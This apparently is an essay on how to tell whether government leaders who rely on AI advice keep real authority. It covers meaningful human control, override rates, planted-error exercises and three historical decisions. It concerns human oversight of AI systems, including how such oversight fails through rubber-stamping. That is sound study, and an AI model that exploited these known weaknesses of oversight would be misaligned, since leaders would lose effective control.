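Both accounts are consistent with leaders who keep the right to decide, use more AI each year and approve most of what they receive. They differ in what they predict for more specific situations.

| Situation | Retained control | Hollowing-out |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis improves | Leaders and advisers spend more of their time on aims and acceptable risks | They spend less time on each decision and take the aims from the draft |
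| An assessment contains an error that staff could find in time | Leaders reject it more often than they reject sound assessments | They approve it about as often as sound ones |
| Staff discover a mistake after a long run of good advice | Checking returns to its earlier level | Checking recovers only partly |
| A government replaces one supplier's model with another that is equally accurate | Recommendations may change, but leaders' decisions mostly don't | Decisions change along with the recommendations |
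| The system fails during a crisis exercise | Decisions take longer, but leaders can still say what they want and why | Staff struggle to produce options, and leaders wait for the system to return |
| An inquiry examines a failure | It finds out why the error got through, and the government restores the missing check | It can't trace the error, or the government leaves its procedures as they were |

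A government could fit the first account in some rows and the second in others. For example, its leaders might argue about aims more than ever but catch fewer factual errors. That would suggest they had kept control over policy but lost some control over any decision that depends on a warning being true.

The removal of Claude from the Pentagon's systems makes the fourth row unusually easy to examine. Officials with access to the records could give the old and new models the same past intelligence, find cases where their recommendations differ, and check whether commanders' decisions in similar cases changed after the switch.

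## Tests for telling real authority from nominal authority

A president who signs an AI recommendation unread has only nominal authority, meaning formal authority without effective control. But when the recommendation is right, nobody can tell this from the order, because a president who weighed the recommendation carefully would have given the same one.

Even a run of approvals is weak evidence of whether a leader exercises real authority. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. A careful leader who catches three in five of its mistakes and never rejects good advice will approve 97% of its recommendations, while a leader who rubber-stamps will approve all of them. If an observer starts out thinking the two kinds of leader are equally likely and then sees 20 approvals in a row, the observer should still think there is a 35% chance that the leader is careful.

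Researchers who study reliance on AI face the same problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the rate at which people agree with an AI doesn't distinguish those who relied on it from those who already held the same view. One solution is to record people's own answers before they see the AI's, then review the cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it "correct self-reliance" when someone keeps a correct initial answer despite wrong advice, and over-reliance when they abandon it.

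A leader could do the same by writing down a provisional view before opening the assessment. This would reveal little about leaders who have no view of their own. If a president writes "I don't know" and then approves the recommendation, the answer came from the system, but deferring to it may still have been sensible.

### What existing standards require

The best-known standard, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives it two conditions, tracking and tracing.

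The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts changed. The idea comes partly from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a viewer might see Roger Federer about to win a Wimbledon final, leave to make coffee, and return to see him serving for the match. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which he also won. He later wins the real match too. The viewer correctly believes that Federer is champion, but would have believed it even if he had lost. A president who approves a true warning from a system that would have issued it even if it were false is in much the same position.

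The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system can fail this test without anyone meaning harm. Its programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the system can do. A software vendor and a president could easily end up in the same position.

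Meaningful human control is weaker than real authority in that the reasons a system tracks may belong to its designers or to legislators instead of the person in charge. A warning system that accurately applied a previous government's rules might be under meaningful human control even if the current president could not influence it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, come closer to what a leader needs. They argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

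- Causal power: they can make a difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see what to do and when.
- Self-control: they can choose an action and carry it out, which someone severely short of sleep may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

A prime minister who could catch a bad assessment but would sign it out of loyalty fails only the test of intentions. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, and they leave open how much is enough because that depends on the task.

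*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. As a result, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign, but a careful leader would also agree often with a very good system.

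Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could adopt the system. A government is unlikely to allow public review of software that assesses secret intelligence, though a legislative committee might do some of the reviewing. Kahn also thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, but prefers the American standard of appropriate human judgement, under which not intervening may sometimes be a person's best choice.

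More recent proposals disagree about what to protect. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace "control" with "command", because control conflicts with the freedom that commanders give their subordinates. Command suits presidents, who delegate most of their work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition of control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that military decisions require a minimum of human agency, whether the standard is called control or judgement.

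*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four properties a system should have: people can reject its outputs without disrupting the rest of the work, they can see which model, data and rules produced an output, difficult cases go to more senior reviewers, and no output triggers an action by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding kinds of oversight, which it calls handover, error detection and synergy.

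The standards differ most in whether a leader who can't judge the advice could still satisfy them.

| Standard | Could a leader who can't judge the advice satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes, by approving the action |
| Meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Possibly, if the system tracks other people's reasons and someone else understands it |
| Four system properties (*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*) | Yes, because having the means to reject an output doesn't show which outputs to reject |
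| Error detection (*Keeping an Eye on AI*) | No |
| Four conditions for effective oversight (Sterz and colleagues) | No, for lack of epistemic access |

### Five questions about a decision

Reviewers could ask five questions about a real decision, even if nobody yet knows whether the advice was right:

1. Could the leader have got another answer in the time available?
2. Did the leader see the rejected options and the dissent?
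3. Can the leader state the main reason for the decision, and what would have changed it?
4. Could the government have functioned with the system switched off?
5. Did the leader set the question that the system answered?

One test is whether the leader had time to check the AI's recommendation. Staff can record when the recommendation arrived, when the decision was due and how long an independent check usually takes. If a check takes 40 minutes and the president had 15, the president could refuse the advice but could not first find out whether it was sound. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish these from real options that are merely unattractive, which would include waiting for a check when the president could do so but would anger an ally.

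**Dissent.** Including dissent somewhere in the briefing isn't enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that had assessed photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only its combined verdict, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that it was correct.

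| | Combined verdict only | Separate assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected when the assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants who saw the two assessments agree were less likely to catch a mistake, while seeing them disagree made almost no difference. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share its errors. A briefing that reported agreement between an AI's readings of satellite images and of intercepts might mislead a president in the same way. However, the participants had no analysts to question, and the display didn't explain what a disagreement meant. Reviewers should therefore check whether the leader saw the disagreement and whether anyone followed it up.

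**Reasons.** Asking a leader what would have changed the decision reveals more than asking for the main reason, which the leader can repeat from the memo. Staff can test the answer in an exercise. Suppose a president approves a blockade, explains that the rival has only two submarines nearby, and says that six would have been a reason to negotiate. Staff later rerun the exercise with six. If the president approves the blockade again without giving a new reason, the number of submarines probably had little effect on the original decision. This test applies the tracking condition to the leader instead of the machine.

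Leaders' confidence in a decision is a poor substitute for this test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the defects, because they made only generic checks or misread the evidence.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people document their reasons for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing, and that auditors check a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons only for disagreement could discourage it, since Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may stop overriding a system if they have to file a report each time and doubt that they could explain themselves well. Niu would go further by having the software block approval of a high-stakes decision until the person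 has asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down a reason. A president could reasonably accept that delay before imposing sanctions, but perhaps not during a missile warning.

**Switching the system off.** An agency can disconnect the AI during an exercise and measure how long staff take to produce an assessment and how good it is. It should give no warning, because in Aghion and Tirole's model losing an adviser suddenly does more harm than a planned loss. The exercise should also test whether staff can reject one recommendation and carry on. If the software prepares orders and supply plans only for the option it prefers, refusing that option could leave the president without a prepared alternative.

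Failing this test shows that the analysis is indispensable, but not that the leader has lost real authority. Failure is much more worrying if the leader also had no time to get another answer.

Reviewers can compare what the leader wanted to know with the instructions staff gave the AI system. The leader doesn't need to have written the instructions, but should know their aims and assumptions. During an exercise, staff can also show the leader the instructions, let the leader correct them and rerun the analysis. If the recommendation changes, whoever wrote the original instructions had more influence than the leader realised.

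### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of recommendations that a leader rejects, may be a misleading measure of the leader's independence. In an exercise, organisers could give a leader 100 yes-or-no recommendations and deliberately make 20 of them wrong.

| | Leader A | Leader B | A leader who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) | 0 |
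| Right recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 8 (10%) | 16 (20%) | 0 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 68 | 80 |

A and B have the same override rate, but only A practises selective override, which means rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice. B rejects advice regardless of its quality and would make better decisions by approving everything. A's result is very unlikely to be luck, because someone who rejected one recommendation in five at random would catch 12 or more of the 20 wrong ones only about once in 10,000 exercises.

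A leader who overrides the AI 20 times could make anywhere from 60 to 100 correct decisions, depending on which recommendations they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time, people follow it two-thirds of the time, and their decisions could be right in anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. A and B differ only in how well they choose.

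Selective override closely fits the definition of real authority because it shows that a leader can recognise bad advice and is willing to reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that also requires both being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

Leaders who override selectively may not make better decisions than they would by approving everything. In the car experiment, participants rejected about 39% of the AI's wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, so they were somewhat selective. But most of the advice was right, and participants were correct only 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

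Leader A could have the same problem with a better system. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, A would catch 30 of them but also reject 95 good ones. A would make 885 correct decisions, compared with 950 from approving everything. A's review could still be worthwhile if approving a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible when the recommendation is to start a war. An agency should report both real authority and accuracy, because they are different.

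Records of refusals raise the same difficulty for organisations. Niu proposes that the people who can block an AI system's release should be independent of the teams that build and optimise it. They should show this independence partly through documented cases in which they delayed or blocked a release. Such cases would show that they were willing to refuse, but not that they delayed or blocked the right systems.

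### Running the exercise

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for checking AI judgement in science that agencies could adapt. People first establish the answer independently and keep a verified copy. They then introduce one known error and compare the results under neutral instructions with those under an explicit request to look for mistakes.

Comparing results with and without an instruction to look for errors would be especially useful for testing leaders and their staff. If a team misses a planted error either way, it probably lacks the knowledge or time to find it, and the agency could provide training or more analysts. If the team finds the error only when asked to look, it has the ability but doesn't normally use it, and the agency could change its routine so that somebody always looks.

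People in such an exercise know that it isn't a crisis, and they may expect planted errors. They are also likely to see many more errors than in their normal work. Sterz and colleagues cite research on "learned carelessness", in which people become less attentive after a system has worked well for some time. An exercise in which a fifth of the advice is wrong would not reproduce this effect. At a more realistic error rate of 2%, the organisers would need 1,000 recommendations to include 20 wrong ones.

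The organisers can also plant only errors they can think of. They can easily insert an arithmetic mistake or an outdated photograph, but a subtle misjudgement of a rival's intentions is harder to plant, and they might not know the right answer themselves. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. A team that misses simple planted errors will probably miss subtler real ones too, but it may miss the subtler ones even if it catches every planted error.

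Heads of government seldom take part in such exercises for long. During an American nuclear war exercise in March 1982, the former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched. An exercise with a stand-in can test the staff and the procedures, which matter a great deal, but not whether the real president would listen to a warning from the staff. A president who took part for an hour might see only five recommendations. If one was wrong, a president who rejected one of the five at random would still have a 20% chance of catching it.

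Governments also have good reason to keep the results secret. A published score showing that a president missed most planted errors would embarrass the president and might encourage a rival to supply false data. A legislative committee could receive the rejection rates without the scenarios, but it would have to trust the agency's account of which recommendations were wrong.

None of the tests should require a leader to fully understand how an assessment came about, since presidents never understood their human advisers that well either. A president doesn't need to know how a language model works to ask what evidence would show that its assessment is wrong.

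### Three decisions

The five questions give different results for the bin Laden raid, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and President Trump's dismissal of the official assessment of Iran's nuclear programme.

| | Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Chinese ship, 2026 | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer in time? | Yes, over months of reviews | Yes, but only just | Yes, his own agencies offered one |
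| Dissent visible? | Yes, with reasons | Apparently not in the report | Yes, in public testimony |
| Main reason, and what would have changed it? | Partly: Obama gave his estimate, but it is unclear what odds would have stopped him | Unknown | Partly: Trump said Iran was very close to a weapon, but not what would have changed his mind |
| Could function without AI? | Yes, no known use of AI | Probably, since people found the error | Yes, no known use of AI |
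| Leader set the question? | Largely, since he had made the search a priority | Unknown | Unknown |

Obama does best on these questions. Trump's answer to the third is incomplete on the most important point, whether better evidence would have changed his mind. In the case of the ship, somebody rejected bad advice because it was bad, but Keating notes that the public doesn't know how anyone discovered the error.

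Each of these cases has only one decision, which is too few to calculate a rate of selective override. Two involved presidents but no known AI analysis, and in the third, which did use AI analysis, the president is not known to have been involved. To apply the tests to a head of government who relied on AI in a crisis, reviewers would need records that no government has published.
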